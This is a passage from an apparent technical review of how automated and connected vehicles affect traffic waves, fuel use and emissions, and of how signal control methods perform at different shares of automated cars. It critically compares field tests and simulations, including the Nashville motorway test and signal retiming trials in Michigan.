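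It also holds only for very slow waves. According to the full formula for G, the human drivers in the example amplify every wave with a period longer than about 17 seconds, by up to 5 percent per car. About 30 percent of cars need the controller to damp a 30-second wave, and 20 percent need it to damp a 96-second wave. The cruise control looks better under the full formula because it amplifies waves shorter than about 40 seconds less than the human drivers do, although it amplifies longer waves more.

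The formula also assumes small disturbances, instant reactions and a single lane, and these limits are harder to correct for. Hard braking, sensor delays and lane changes break those assumptions, and Wang, Acedo Aguilar and Velez-Reyes (2025), in *Traffic Smoothing Through Automated Vehicle Control with Optimal Parameter Selection*, warn that linearised models may miss the strongly nonlinear behaviour of mixed traffic. Theorists are still refining the critical share. *How many autonomous vehicles are required to stabilize traffic flow?* (2024) looks for the controller settings that need the fewest automated cars, and *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) derives three lower bounds on the share, some more conservative than others. A negative average D is good evidence that waves will grow, but a controller with a positive average D still has to pass a simulation with delays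 and a test on a road.

### Tests of commercial cruise control

Early simulations suggested that adaptive cruise control (ACC) could greatly reduce congestion. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) cites two simulation studies in which a 20 percent share of ACC cars nearly eliminated congestion or suppressed jams. The simulated cars followed idealised rules such as the Intelligent Driver Model. Carmakers do not publish the rules their systems follow, so researchers had to measure how those cars behave.

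In the best-known test, published in 2020, Gunter and colleagues collected more than 1,200 miles (1,900 km) of car-following data from seven different ACC vehicles and found all of them unstable at every setting they tried. In a line of eight cars, a speed disturbance of 6 mph (10 km/h) grew to 19 mph (31 km/h). The last car slowed below its ACC's minimum speed, and the ACC switched off. If the disturbance grew by the same percentage at each of the seven followers, each car amplified it by about 18 percent, far more than the human drivers in the example above.

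Korbmacher and colleagues report that other teams have found much the same. Makridis and colleagues saw clear instability in five cars from four manufacturers on a Swedish test track, with response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds. Ciuffo and colleagues confirmed the instability with ten cars in Hungary. In the 500 km convoy on public roads described earlier, lines of more than three or four ACC cars became unstable enough to risk collisions.

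The slow response is the likely cause. Korbmacher and colleagues blame manufacturers' preference for a smooth, comfortable ride. They illustrate the problem with a simple model in which each car adjusts its speed to suit its gap. In this model, a line of cars is stable only if the time gap is at least twice the time a car takes to adjust, so a car that takes 1 second to adjust must keep a gap of at least 2 seconds.

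Drivers might be able to restore stability by choosing a longer gap, but the measurements only partly support this. OpenACC, a database that combines several car-following experiments, shows that longer gap settings promote stability, whereas Gunter and colleagues found instability at all settings. Even if the longest setting works, it greatly reduces a lane's capacity.

The review also concludes that commercial ACC often keeps traffic less stable than human drivers do. This comparison is less certain than the finding that ACC is unstable, because the study cited for it found that ACC cars and human drivers had similar reaction times. The main tests also date from 2019 to 2021, and manufacturers may have changed their software since. Forecasters would be safer assuming that ACC amplifies waves about as much as human drivers do, then running a second case in which it amplifies them more. A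 forecast in which ordinary ACC smooths traffic needs supporting measurements from the particular car models.

Communication between automated cars seems to keep them from amplifying traffic waves. Milanés and Shladover tested four cars that could run either adaptive cruise control (ACC) or cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), which adds communication between cars. The line of cars was unstable with ACC and stable with CACC. Since the cars were the same, the difference most likely came from the control system. At low shares, though, few CACC cars follow another car they can communicate with.

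### One controlled car on a ring road

In 2008, Sugiyama and colleagues showed that traffic waves can form without a bottleneck, accident or lane change. They had 22 cars drive around a circular track, evenly spaced at first. Small variations in driving grew until a jam formed and travelled backward around the circle.

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the experiment on a slightly larger, 260-metre circle and tried to remove the wave by controlling one car. They used 21 cars in two experiments and 22 in the third, so the controlled car was about 5 percent of the traffic. They told the other drivers to drive as if in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that nobody would smooth the wave by accident, and waves appeared in all three experiments.

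The remedy was to have the controlled car drive at the average speed of the traffic. It then covers the same distance in the same time as the cars around it, with less braking and accelerating, and the cars behind it do the same. The team tried three versions:

- In experiment A, a controller called FollowerStopper held a speed chosen by an observer and slowed only when the gap became short. If the car was not closing on the one ahead, that meant less than 6 metres.
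- In experiment B, a trained human driver did the same job by watching the speedometer, at 14 and later 16 mph.
- In experiment C, the controller worked out the speed for itself by averaging the car's own speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap. It sped up slightly when the gap grew long.

The table compares the period when the wave first appeared with the best period under control. Fuel use is averaged over all the cars.

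| Experiment | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Change in fuel | Hard braking (events per car per km) | Change in flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, FollowerStopper | 24.6 to 14.1 | −42.5% | 8.58 to 0.12 | +14.1% |
| B, trained driver | 21.8 to 17.0 | −22.1% | 9.50 to 2.27 | +9.8% |
| C, self-set speed | 29.0 to 20.9 | −28.1% | 9.66 to 2.47 | −2.5% |

FollowerStopper's effect on the wave depended on its speed setting. At 7.5 metres per second, the setting matched the traffic's average speed and the wave almost disappeared. When the observer raised it to 8, the car kept catching up with the one ahead and the wave came back.

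The slow-wave test helps explain how one car could smooth the traffic of 20 others. If the others behave like the human drivers in the example, the controlled car needs a D above 32. FollowerStopper doesn't respond to the gap until it becomes short, so its fs is almost zero and its D is very large. Commercial ACC, by contrast, continually corrects its gap. Korbmacher and colleagues describe the ring-road car as using ACC with a long time gap, but Stern and colleagues wrote their controllers specifically to smooth traffic, so their results are not evidence that commercial ACC does the same.

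Waves are also unusually easy to remove on a ring. A wave there keeps returning to the same controlled car, while on an open road it passes each car once. Drivers on the ring also can't change lanes to fill the gap that the controlled car opens.

### Why one account reports 43 percent and another 15 percent

Reports of the ring-road experiment give very different fuel savings. Piccoli (2023), in *Control of multi-agent systems*, reports a 43 percent cut in fuel use, measured through the diagnostic ports of all the cars. This is the 42.5 percent from experiment A, rounded. It compares the best 55 seconds of control with the 47 seconds when the wave was strongest.

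Other comparisons within the same experiment give smaller savings. When the observer returned to the best speed setting later in the run, fuel use was 16.7 litres per 100 km, 32 percent less than during the wave period. Weighted by distance, fuel use averaged about 16.4 litres per 100 km while the controller was on, 15 percent less than the 19.2 averaged over all the time it was off, including the calm start before any wave had formed. The 15 percent figure probably understates the effect, because traffic stayed fairly smooth for a while after the controller went off.

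The published 15 percent has a different origin. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) lists a 15 percent cut in carbon dioxide (CO2) for FollowerStopper on a closed track, calculated with MOVES, the US government's vehicle emissions model. The 2017 paper contains no CO2 result, so the figure probably comes from a 2019 air quality study by much of the same team, which Ji and colleagues also cite.

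The 43 percent comes from fuel readings on particular cars, many of them large vans and pickups, in the best minute of the best experiment. The 15 percent comes from a model that assigns standard emission rates to each combination of speed and engine load, and it may also cover different periods. The gap can't be explained by one figure measuring fuel and the other CO2, because a car's CO2 emissions are proportional to the fuel it burns. Neither figure is suitable as a forecast for a real road, and any policy document that cites the 43 percent is using the most favourable of several possible comparisons.

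### The Nashville test

The ring-road team and others then formed the CIRCLES consortium to test the idea in real traffic. On five mornings in November 2022, they sent 100 cars with modified cruise control into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, where 276 cameras track every vehicle along 4.2 miles (6.8 km) of road. *CIRCLES*, the US energy department's record of the project, gives the local share of controlled cars as "upwards of 2%".

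A central planner estimated the speed that would smooth traffic on each stretch of road and sent it to the cars, where onboard controllers determined how closely to follow it. Engineers derived some of these controllers from equations and trained others by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error in simulation.

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed result for surrounding traffic. Its controller, used on a single Toyota RAV4, calculates three accelerations and applies the lowest. The first ensures that the RAV4 can stop if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. The second moves the RAV4 towards a target speed, which is set by the planner or based on the recent average speed of the car ahead. The third slows the RAV4 early and gently when the car ahead is expected to brake.

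They followed one wave as it passed the car. The variance of speed, a measure of how widely speeds differ from their average, was 19.6 square metres per second squared among vehicles up to 1,400 metres ahead of the car and 9.4 among those up to 400 metres behind it, a drop of 52 percent. The drop was only 22 percent among vehicles up to 1,000 metres behind, and among those up to 1,400 metres behind, the variance was 5 percent higher than ahead.

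This is direct evidence that one car can smooth the traffic behind it on an open motorway, but it comes from a single car and a single wave. Hayat and colleagues compared traffic ahead of the car with traffic behind it, and waves also change by themselves as they travel. They partly address this by showing that the wave persisted in another lane with no controlled car. The smoothing may also not be due entirely to automation, because the controller could engage only above 20 mph (32 km/h), and when slow traffic had switched it off, the driver followed its commands by hand.

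The share of cars that must be controlled depends partly on the distance over which each one smooths traffic. With 50 cars per kilometre in a lane, a 2 percent share puts one controlled car in every kilometre. If each smooths about 600 metres, waves can build up again before they meet the next one. A 4 percent share would close this gap if the controlled cars were evenly spaced, but they seldom are.

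A large drop in speed variation can save little fuel. Wang and colleagues simulated a line of ten cars in which their controller cut speed oscillations by up to 47 percent but fuel use by at most 2.7 percent. The 52 percent drop in variance at Nashville is therefore not a measure of fuel saved.

Several papers on the test appeared in a journal in 2025, including the final version of Hayat and colleagues' work. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* describes how the team planned and ran the test. For another of the 2025 papers, on a controller trained by reinforcement learning, Ji and colleagues list a CO2 reduction of 12 to 16 percent in the field and 35 percent in simulations that replayed recorded traffic. Their list does not separate the field savings of the controlled cars from those of the traffic behind them. The figure of at least 10 percent on the CIRCLES Consortium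 website was the project's goal.

An earlier simulation by some of the same researchers suggests what a larger share might do. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replayed speeds recorded on Interstate 24 at the head of a simulated line of 200 vehicles. With 4 percent of the vehicles controlled, miles per gallon improved by more than 15 percent where waves were strong, which corresponds to about 13 percent less fuel. Most waves disappeared at a 10 percent share. Fewer disappeared at 4 percent, and fewer still when the simulated drivers could change lanes. Traffic flow fell because the controlled cars opened larger gaps.

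The effect on the whole motorway is still uncertain. Ji and colleagues, several of whom worked on the Nashville test, wrote in 2026 that the real-world potential of wave smoothing at scale "remains largely unquantified".

### An upper estimate from nine weeks of motorway traffic

Ji and colleagues measured the potential gain from smoother driving. They used camera data from morning rush hours on the same stretch of Interstate 24, covering 40 usable days over nine weeks between May and July 2024. From maps of average speed, they reconstructed more than 500,000 vehicle journeys. For each journey they calculated a smoother version with the same start, finish and travel time, in which the car never overtook the original or fell more than 0.1 miles (160 metres) behind it. They then ran both versions through MOVES.

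For passenger cars, smoothing cut CO2 by 9.8 to 14.1 percent, depending on the lane. It cut nitrogen oxides by 29 to 36 percent, because their emission rates rise more steeply than CO2's under hard acceleration. Most of the CO2 saving needed little space, since a limit of 0.02 miles (32 metres) still gave a cut of 6 to 11 percent. The saving was largest for lorries, at 26 to 32 percent with the 0.1-mile limit.

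The daily saving ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 percent. It was smallest on a day when an incident closed several lanes, and in very slow traffic smoothing sometimes increased emissions. A car cannot smooth out a long standstill without leaving a very large gap, so the method works best on moderate waves in moving traffic and is less suited to the worst congestion.

These percentages are potentials because the calculation is based on the whole journey, known in advance, while a real controller has to predict what the traffic ahead will do. They cover only journeys with an average speed below 50 mph (80 km/h), so they do not apply to all the fuel used on the road. They could also be too low, because the calculation leaves out any benefit to the cars behind and the averaged speed maps hide some of the sharp accelerations that smoothing would remove.

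The total saving depends largely on how much the cars behind benefit. Suppose 5 percent of cars smooth their own driving perfectly and each emits 12 percent less CO2. If no other cars benefit, CO2 from congested traffic falls by only 0.6 percent. If each of them also smooths the driving of ten followers equally well, 55 percent of the traffic benefits and the total falls by 6.6 percent. The figure of ten followers is invented, and the published Nashville measurements are too few to replace it with a reliable one.

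Ring-road percentages are a poor guide to motorways because the ring had about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as Ji and colleagues find typical of real traffic, and all its cars drove below 30 mph (48 km/h). Cars that brake and accelerate ten times as often can save much more fuel when the waves are damped.

### What carries over to streets with signals

On a street with traffic lights, most stops are unrelated to string stability, because a red light stops stable and unstable lines of cars alike. Waves also have little room to grow between lights. At 5 percent per car, the highest rate for the human drivers in the example, a disturbance of 1 km/h grows to only 1.7 km/h by the end of a line of 12 cars, which is trivial compared with a full stop from 50 km/h. Saving fuel at red lights requires better signal timing or eco-driving.

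Unstable cruise control could still disrupt traffic on city streets. If each car amplified the same disturbance by 18 percent, as Gunter and colleagues' test with a line of eight cars implies, it would grow to about 6 km/h. A bus pulling out or a car slowing to turn might then make the last cars in a group brake hard, and some could miss the green light. But Gunter and colleagues measured cars in steady following, and many older ACC systems do not work at low speed, so the size of the effect on a city street is a guess.

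Space is the other obstacle. A 160-metre gap would take up more than half of a 300-metre block and could push the queue back into the intersection behind. Even a 32-metre gap has room for four or five waiting cars, and other drivers will use it to change lanes. There is also little urban evidence. Ji and colleagues cite one small field test on urban roads, in which a single controlled car received speed and position data from a vehicle farther ahead. They list a 20 percent cut in CO2, but congestion was mild and the test set no limit on the gap.

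In a city estimate, savings from wave smoothing therefore apply mainly to urban motorways and long stretches without signals, and only to traffic there that is congested but moving. Applying the ring-road or motorway percentages to all the fuel burned in a city would overstate the savings, because red lights cause most of the stops on thousands of streets.

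## Choosing signal and intersection control for a given share

On streets with traffic lights, the same automated share can shorten journeys under one kind of signal control and lengthen them under another.

Erdağı, Silgu and Çelikoğlu (2019), in *Emission Effects of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, simulated rising shares of CACC cars on two invented networks with fixed-time and adaptive signals. The adaptive signals could hold the green on priority roads for up to twice its normal length, until detectors found a gap of more than 20 seconds. On the more complex network, a 25 percent CACC share cut total travel time by 10 percent with fixed-time signals and 4 percent with adaptive ones, but a 100 percent share raised it by 0.2 and 12 percent respectively. On the simpler network, travel time fell by 19 to 30 percent in every case.

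The paper does not explain the loss, but one possible cause is that steady traffic seldom leaves a 20-second gap, so the priority road keeps its green light while the cross street waits. The CACC cars kept a headway of at least 2 seconds, no shorter than an ordinary human driver's, so the percentages are a poor forecast for any real city. But the results are a good reason to test each share with each kind of control a city might use.

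### Fixed-time plans

A fixed-time plan sets the cycle length (the time a signal takes to go through all its phases), the split of green time between phases, and the offset between the start of green at one signal and the next. It needs no automated or connected cars. An engineer counts the traffic on each approach and divides it by the saturation flow. The result, the flow ratio, is the fraction of the hour for which that approach needs a green light. Each phase then gets green time in proportion to its flow ratio. A common formula for the cycle length, published by Webster in 1958, is

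C = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − Y)

where L is the time lost in each cycle, in seconds, and Y is the sum of the flow ratios, taking the busiest approach in each phase.

These plans fail when traffic changes and nobody updates them. American agencies usually retime a signal every three to five years, and Michigan's transport department does so about every ten, according to *Automatic Signal Retiming for Large Scale Networks with Vehicle Trajectory Data* (Jerome, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Automation can also make plans outdated, because it changes saturation flow, by different amounts on different streets.

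This example uses invented traffic volumes and the headways from the earlier capacity table. A main street carries 850 vehicles per hour in its busiest lane, and half of them are connected and automated. The cross street carries 700, and 10 percent of those are connected and automated. The saturation flow is 2,000 vehicles per hour of green on the main street and 1,793 on the cross street. The signal has a 90-second cycle to match neighbouring signals and loses 10 seconds per cycle, leaving 80 seconds of green to divide between the two streets.

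The flow ratios are 850/2,000 = 0.425 and 700/1,793 = 0.390, which add up to 0.815. The main street should therefore get 80 × 0.425/0.815 = 41.7 seconds of green. An engineer who knows only the city's average share would use one saturation flow for both streets and divide the green in proportion to traffic.

| Basis for the split | Green, main / cross (seconds) | Traffic as a share of capacity, main / cross | Average delay (seconds) |
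|---|---|---|---|
| One saturation flow for both streets | 43.9 / 36.1 | 87% / 97% | 70 |
| Each street's own saturation flow | 41.7 / 38.3 | 92% / 92% | 47 |

An error of about 2 seconds increases delay by 50%, because it pushes the cross street close to its capacity. The delays are calculated from the two main terms of Webster's delay formula, which assumes that the peak lasts long enough for queues to settle, so the difference would be smaller in a one-hour peak.

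The street with more automated cars gets less green time than it would based on traffic volume alone, because its queue clears faster. If both streets were overloaded, a controller designed to pass as many vehicles as possible would instead favour that street, because each second of green there lets more cars through. The city has to choose between these approaches before anyone can calculate the best signal plan.

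### Retiming signals from a small sample of connected cars

Connected cars can improve signal timing long before they can raise capacity. At a 7 percent share, only about 1 car in 200 is a connected car following another one, so closer following adds almost no capacity. But every connected car can report its position, even with a human driver. University of Michigan's *Improving traffic signal timing with a handful of connected vehicles* (2024) gives the example of a connected car that stops about 100 feet (30 metres) from an intersection, probably behind at least three or four others. Data from a car that passes without stopping is also useful because it indicates that the car met no queue.

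The engineer can get a larger sample by collecting reports for several weeks. On a street with 600 vehicles per hour, a 7 percent share gives 42 reports an hour, or 3,150 over five midday hours on each of 15 weekdays.

Wang, Jerome and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic light optimization with low penetration rate vehicle trajectory data*, describe a system that uses such reports, in this case from General Motors cars, as its only traffic data. It works in five steps:

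1. It collects several weeks of journeys from the same part of the day and shifts each one by a whole number of signal cycles, so that they all overlap in a single cycle.
2. It calculates each car's delay by comparing the time it left the intersection with the time it would have arrived without a signal or queue.
3. It estimates what share of traffic the reporting cars make up. A lower share implies more unseen cars and longer queues, so the system looks for the share at which a queue model gives the same average delay as the reports.
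4. It uses the model to predict delays and stops with other timings, counting each stop as 10 seconds of delay.
5. It proposes a new plan wherever the predicted benefit is large enough, and engineers compare delays before and after the change.

The method assumes that reporting cars are a random sample of traffic, which may not hold if they are all one manufacturer's newer models. It also requires that the intersection approach can clear its queue on average. If arrivals exceed capacity, the queue grows from cycle to cycle and there is no typical cycle to reconstruct.

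The team tried the system in Birmingham, Michigan, in March 2022. More than three-quarters of the city's 34 signals had gone over two years without retiming. The system identified possible improvements at two isolated intersections and on two of the three main corridors. On the corridors, engineers changed only the offsets. The table gives averages per vehicle at each signal.

| Corridor and period | Delay (seconds) | Change in delay | Change in stops |
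|---|---|---|---|
| Adams Road, morning peak | 13.9 to 10.9 | −22% | −29% |
| Adams Road, all periods | 13.9 to 12.2 | −12% | −19% |
| Old Woodward Avenue, morning peak | 19.0 to 16.1 | −16% | −6% |
| Old Woodward Avenue, midday | 17.7 to 17.9 | +1% | −9% |
| Old Woodward Avenue, all periods | 18.3 to 17.6 | −4% | −11% |

The trial's headline figures, cuts of up to 20 percent in delay and 30 percent in stops, are close to the morning results for Adams Road. Over all periods, the saving on that road was 1.7 seconds per signal, or about 10 seconds for a car that passes all six. Wang and colleagues left out the side streets because green time there had not changed, but drivers who turn from them onto the corridor now meet different offsets. The study compared three weeks in March with three in April, so differences in traffic may explain part of the change.

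The later test, in Pontiac, Michigan, had a better comparison because a consultant had recently retimed the seven signals, on a 2.5-mile (4 km) stretch of Telegraph Road, using ordinary traffic counts. Jerome and colleagues designed a plan from data that predated the consultant's work, using reports from about 7 percent of vehicles, and the road agency installed it in 2025. This time they changed cycle lengths, splits and schedules as well as offsets. Compared with the original timings, their plan cut delay by 17.4 percent and stops by 20.4 percent, while the consultant's cut them by 13.7 and 14.9 percent. Their plan also cost up to 35 percent less. It reduced delay by only about 4 percentage points more than competent conventional retiming, so the larger benefit may be that cheap data allow cities to retime signals more often.

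Jerome and colleagues cite two other projects that used similar data. One in Indiana scanned more than 2,000 signals and adjusted nine, cutting average delay by up to 53 seconds. The other was a trial of Google's Green Light in Jakarta, where average travel time fell from 14.6 to 9.5 seconds. Their figure of up to 40 percent fewer stops in Birmingham matches one direction of Adams Road at midday. Across both directions, stops fell by 21 percent in that period. According to the project page, *OSaaS*, General Motors has licensed the Birmingham system, which is to be developed further through federal grants and a commercial venture.

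None of these savings comes from automated driving, and cities can achieve them now, so a forecast should include retimed signals in its comparison case as well.

### Adaptive signals

An adaptive signal responds to the traffic present in the current cycle. The simplest kind, usually called actuated, extends a green while detectors keep registering cars, up to a maximum. Every few seconds, max-pressure control takes the number of vehicles waiting to enter the intersection for each permitted movement and subtracts the number just beyond it. It then gives green to the phase with the largest total, which avoids sending cars into a street that is already full. Baluja, Covell and Sukthankar (2017), in *Traffic Lights with Auction-Based Controllers*, used small auctions to choose between phases. They trained and tested the controllers on months of phone location data from Mountain View and Chicago.

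All of this works without connected cars if there are roadside detectors, but the obstacle is upkeep. Jerome and colleagues report that only 2 to 5 percent of American signals have fully adaptive systems, although the first such systems date from the early 1970s. One faulty detector can disrupt the signal timing, and some agencies have gone back to fixed plans because their systems could not adjust to long-term changes in traffic.

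Connected cars could replace the detectors, but a signal that must react within seconds cannot rely on a sample that takes three weeks to collect. At 600 vehicles per hour, 15 cars arrive in a 90-second cycle. If 7 percent of cars are connected, a third of cycles contain no connected car. That falls to 21 percent of cycles when 10 percent of cars are connected, 4 percent when 20 percent are, and 1 percent when 25 percent are.

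*Cooperative Vehicular Traffic Monitoring in Realistic Low Penetration Scenarios* (2018) reports useful traffic indicators when around 10 percent of vehicles are connected, though vehicle counts are much more sensitive to the share than average speed is. In a simulation of an arterial road in Ann Arbor, the method in *Traffic state estimation using stochastic Lagrangian dynamics* (2018) captured queues well at 20 percent. The US Department of Transportation's *Simulation of Connected Vehicle Trajectory-based Adaptive Control Algorithm in Michigan* (2024) reports that most existing controllers need around 25 percent. It also describes a controller for lower shares that estimates delay from probabilities. In simulation, this controller cut delay by up to 16.3 percent compared with actuated signals.

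The effect of signal control also depends on driving behaviour. *MIXSim* (Haris and Roncoli, 2026) simulated a grid of 16 signals, modelling traffic as a flow through short road segments. It compared equal fixed green times, fixed green times proportional to demand, and max-pressure control. The max-pressure version gave more weight to vehicles with longer time gaps because those vehicles take longer to clear. Human drivers kept a 3-second gap. The table gives the total time, in vehicle-hours, that 5,760 vehicles spent in the network, including waiting to enter it.

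| CAV time gap | Control | 25% CAVs | 50% CAVs | 75% CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 seconds | Equal fixed greens | 1,753 | 1,223 | 730 |
| 0.9 seconds | Max pressure | 1,594 | 1,093 | 638 |
| 3.6 seconds | Equal fixed greens | 2,461 | 2,621 | 2,782 |
| 3.6 seconds | Max pressure | 2,268 | 2,419 | 2,574 |

Under every control, adding more CAVs helped when they followed closely and hurt when they were more cautious than human drivers. Compared with equal greens, max pressure saved 7 to 13 percent and proportional greens saved 5 to 9 percent. Max pressure saved the most with many closely following CAVs. But the last vehicles took longer to leave under max pressure. With 75 percent CAVs and short gaps, they left 11.5 minutes after demand ended instead of 8.4.

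The human drivers in this model leave far too long a gap. At 3 seconds, it gives a saturation flow of 1,000 vehicles per hour, little more than half the usual figure, while CAVs with the short gap reach 2,400. The effect is clearest in a test at a single intersection, where each approach had green half the time and a peak demand of 850 vehicles per hour. With only human drivers, each approach could pass 500 vehicles per hour, so long queues formed. Total time fell from 243 vehicle-hours without CAVs to 38 at a 75 percent share and 36 at 100 percent. The gain levels off because, by the model's formula, capacity matches demand at a share of about 71 percent. At an ordinary saturation flow of 1,800, each approach could have passed 900 vehicles per hour without any CAVs, and most of the improvement would have disappeared.

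In their other 2026 paper, Haris and Roncoli let a central controller choose both the green times and the CAVs' routes. At the start of each 120-second cycle, it measures the queued CAVs and human-driven cars separately and estimates each approach's saturation flow from the mix. It then solves a mixed-integer program, an optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, for the next two to five cycles. It applies the result for one cycle, then repeats the process with new measurements. A laptop needed about 2 seconds per cycle when the controller planned two cycles ahead.

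One study tested a signal controller in a microsimulation of 16 signals joined by single-lane streets 200 metres long, mostly with equal numbers of CAVs and human drivers. Average delay was 141 seconds per kilometre with fixed signals. Looking five cycles ahead, the controller cut this to 93 when it assumed a constant saturation flow and to 87 when it used the actual mix of vehicles in each queue. Using the actual mix therefore accounted for about a tenth of the reduction. When the controller looked three cycles ahead, the two methods differed by 2 seconds per kilometre, well within the variation between runs.

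The other nine-tenths came from optimising signals and routes together. The experiment cannot separate their effects because the fixed-signal case had no central routing. All vehicles, including the human-driven half, also had to communicate with the signals. A city with 50 percent CAVs and no data from the other cars would need detectors to measure the same queues.

### Controlling signals and vehicle speeds together

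The next option is to control the cars as well as the lights. In the simplest version, the signal sends information to the cars but receives none from them. *Automatic and efficient driving strategies while approaching a traffic light* (Treiber and Kesting, 2014) simulated cars that knew in advance when the light would change. The cars could brake early, get ready to start before the light turned green, or time their approach to cross the stop line already moving. At a top speed of 50 km/h, the number of stops fell by about 15 percent, and the other measures, including capacity, fuel use and travel time, improved by about 4 percent. Even a single equipped car can use this information, so this form of eco-driving is possible at very low shares.

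In full joint control, a computer adjusts the signal timing and the cars' movements together. Tzortzoglou and Beaver (2025), in *Mixed Traffic*, consider this too slow for real-time use with many vehicles. Controllers usually avoid the problem by fixing the crossing times first and planning speeds afterwards. In Tzortzoglou and Beaver's controller, the signal keeps its existing plan and sends it to approaching CAVs. Each CAV finds a green period it can reach within its speed and acceleration limits, then restricts its acceleration to arrive during that period. If it would come too close to the car in front, keeping a safe distance takes priority. The design needs no communication between cars and allows right turns on red, but it assumes that messages from the signal arrive without appreciable delay or error.

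Human drivers limit how precisely a controller can plan arrival times. If seven cars are ahead of a CAV and half of all cars are CAVs, the chance that none of the seven has a human driver is below 1 percent, so the CAV's arrival time will nearly always depend on a driver the controller cannot direct. Schedules accurate to the second therefore need a CAV share close to 100 percent, but advice to individual cars can help even at low shares.

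In *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments*, Sekar and Nezamoddini (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a controller for a simulated four-way intersection with 12 lanes. The controller set the signals, assigned lanes to CAVs, human drivers or both, and resolved conflicts between vehicles. The simulation assumed perfect communication and time gaps of 0.8 seconds for CAVs and 1.5 seconds for human drivers. They report 24 percent less delay than with fixed timing, and 3.58 safety violations per 100 vehicles instead of 5.06. Violations include running red lights, braking hard and coming too close to a collision.

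A separate test varied the share, with 20 runs at each level:

| CAV share | Total delay (seconds) | Throughput (vehicles per minute) | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,381 | 56.5 | 5,540 |
| 20% | 2,931 | 56.0 | 5,025 |
| 40% | 3,207 | 55.6 | 4,817 |
| 60% | 3,088 | 56.0 | 4,931 |
| 80% | 3,172 | 56.0 | 4,990 |
| 100% | 3,307 | 56.3 | 5,417 |

Sekar and Nezamoddini conclude that performance improves up to a CAV share of about 60 percent and then levels off. That peak is in the program's test score, which combines several goals and was less than 1 percent better at 60 percent than with no CAVs. Delay was lowest at 20 percent and violations at 40 percent. Most differences are also small compared with the spread between runs. For example, delay at 60 percent was 293 seconds lower than at zero, but individual runs typically differed from their average by 700 to 900 seconds. The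 fall in delay at 20 percent is better supported, though it is the best of many comparisons.

Throughput hardly changed because it had already reached a limit that closer following did not raise, which the paper attributes to the road layout. The paper also contradicts itself. Its text describes a 66 percent fall in delay between no CAVs and all CAVs, but its table shows 2 percent. It calls a 1.59 ratio of human drivers' delay to CAVs' delay an improvement, but also describes the gap as 11 percent wider than with another learned controller. The study's evidence for a 60 percent threshold is too weak to justify building one into a forecast.

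### Intersections without traffic lights

If every car could communicate, an intersection would not need lights. In the best-known design, from Dresner and Stone's *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (2008), cars reserve a path across. An approaching car sends a computer at the intersection its expected arrival time, speed, size and intended turn. The computer divides the intersection into small tiles and simulates the car's path across them. If no other reservation uses the same tile at the same moment, the computer confirms the request. Otherwise it rejects the request, and the car slows down and sends a new one for a later time.

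If vehicles reserve space in the intersection before they arrive, those on crossing paths can pass within moments of each other instead of waiting for a signal phase to end. In simulation, delays were far lower than with traffic lights. But the system works only if every vehicle can make a reservation and keep to it. A single human driver who arrives without one makes the intersection unsafe for everyone.

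Dresner and Stone therefore added a hybrid version with lights for human drivers. The computer treats every path with a green light as occupied. An automated car facing a red light may still cross if it can reserve a path that avoids these. This seldom helps in mixed traffic, because an automated car behind a human driver at a red light has to wait too. If cars queue in random order, the average number of automated cars ahead of the first human driver is p/(1 − p), where p is the automated share, which gives one car at a 50 percent share and nine at 90 percent.

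Sharon and Stone, in *A Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles at Intersections* (2017), report that the earlier system offers little or no improvement over ordinary signals until about 90 percent of cars are automated. Their alternative uses sensors to detect approaching human-driven cars and blocks a green path only when a human driver is using it. In simulation, it reduced delay for automated cars even when they were only 1 percent of traffic. At that share, however, so few cars benefit that average delay barely changes.

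A more recent method uses the automated cars themselves to control traffic at an intersection, without lights or reservations. In *Learning to Control and Coordinate Mixed Traffic Through Robot Vehicles at Complex and Unsignalized Intersections* (2023), Dawei Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train automated cars to decide whether to enter an intersection or stop before it. Each car decides based on the queues and waiting times on each approach and the vehicles already crossing. When it stops, it also holds back the human drivers behind it, partly replacing a red light.

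In one set of simulations, making 5 percent of cars automated prevented congestion at 700 vehicles per hour at an intersection with no other control. Without automated cars, congestion formed there at 200 vehicles per hour. Average waiting time was shorter than with traffic signals only when the automated share exceeded 60 percent. Between those two shares, using automated cars to control the intersection could be a useful backup during a power cut, but a city would otherwise do better to keep using its traffic signals. The method also relies on human drivers behaving at an unmarked intersection as the simulated ones do, which nobody has shown.

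### Pedestrians, cyclists and buses

Most of these models include only cars, so they overstate the gains possible on a real street. Pedestrians need a minimum green time to cross, which better car-following cannot shorten. If both streets in the earlier green-time example are 24 metres wide, a pedestrian walking at the usual American design speed of 1.07 metres per second needs about 22 seconds to cross, plus 7 seconds to set off, so each phase must last about 30 seconds.

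If every car were connected and both saturation flows reached 3,600, Webster's formula would give a 35-second cycle with 25 seconds of total green. But pedestrians need 30 seconds of green in each of the two phases, so with 10 seconds of lost time the shortest cycle is 70 seconds. Cars would wait far longer than the car-only model predicts, and much of the extra capacity would go unused. The 20-second minimum green in Haris and Roncoli's max-pressure tests would be too short for this crossing, while the 30-second minimum in their network controller would be just long enough.

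Pedestrians are harder to accommodate in reservation systems because they cannot send a request or commit to an arrival time. The intersection would have to close the crossing tiles to cars for 20 to 30 seconds whenever someone wanted to cross, which at a busy downtown corner would work much like a red light. Learned control at intersections without signals also leaves pedestrian crossing unresolved, since there would be no light showing when it was safe to go.

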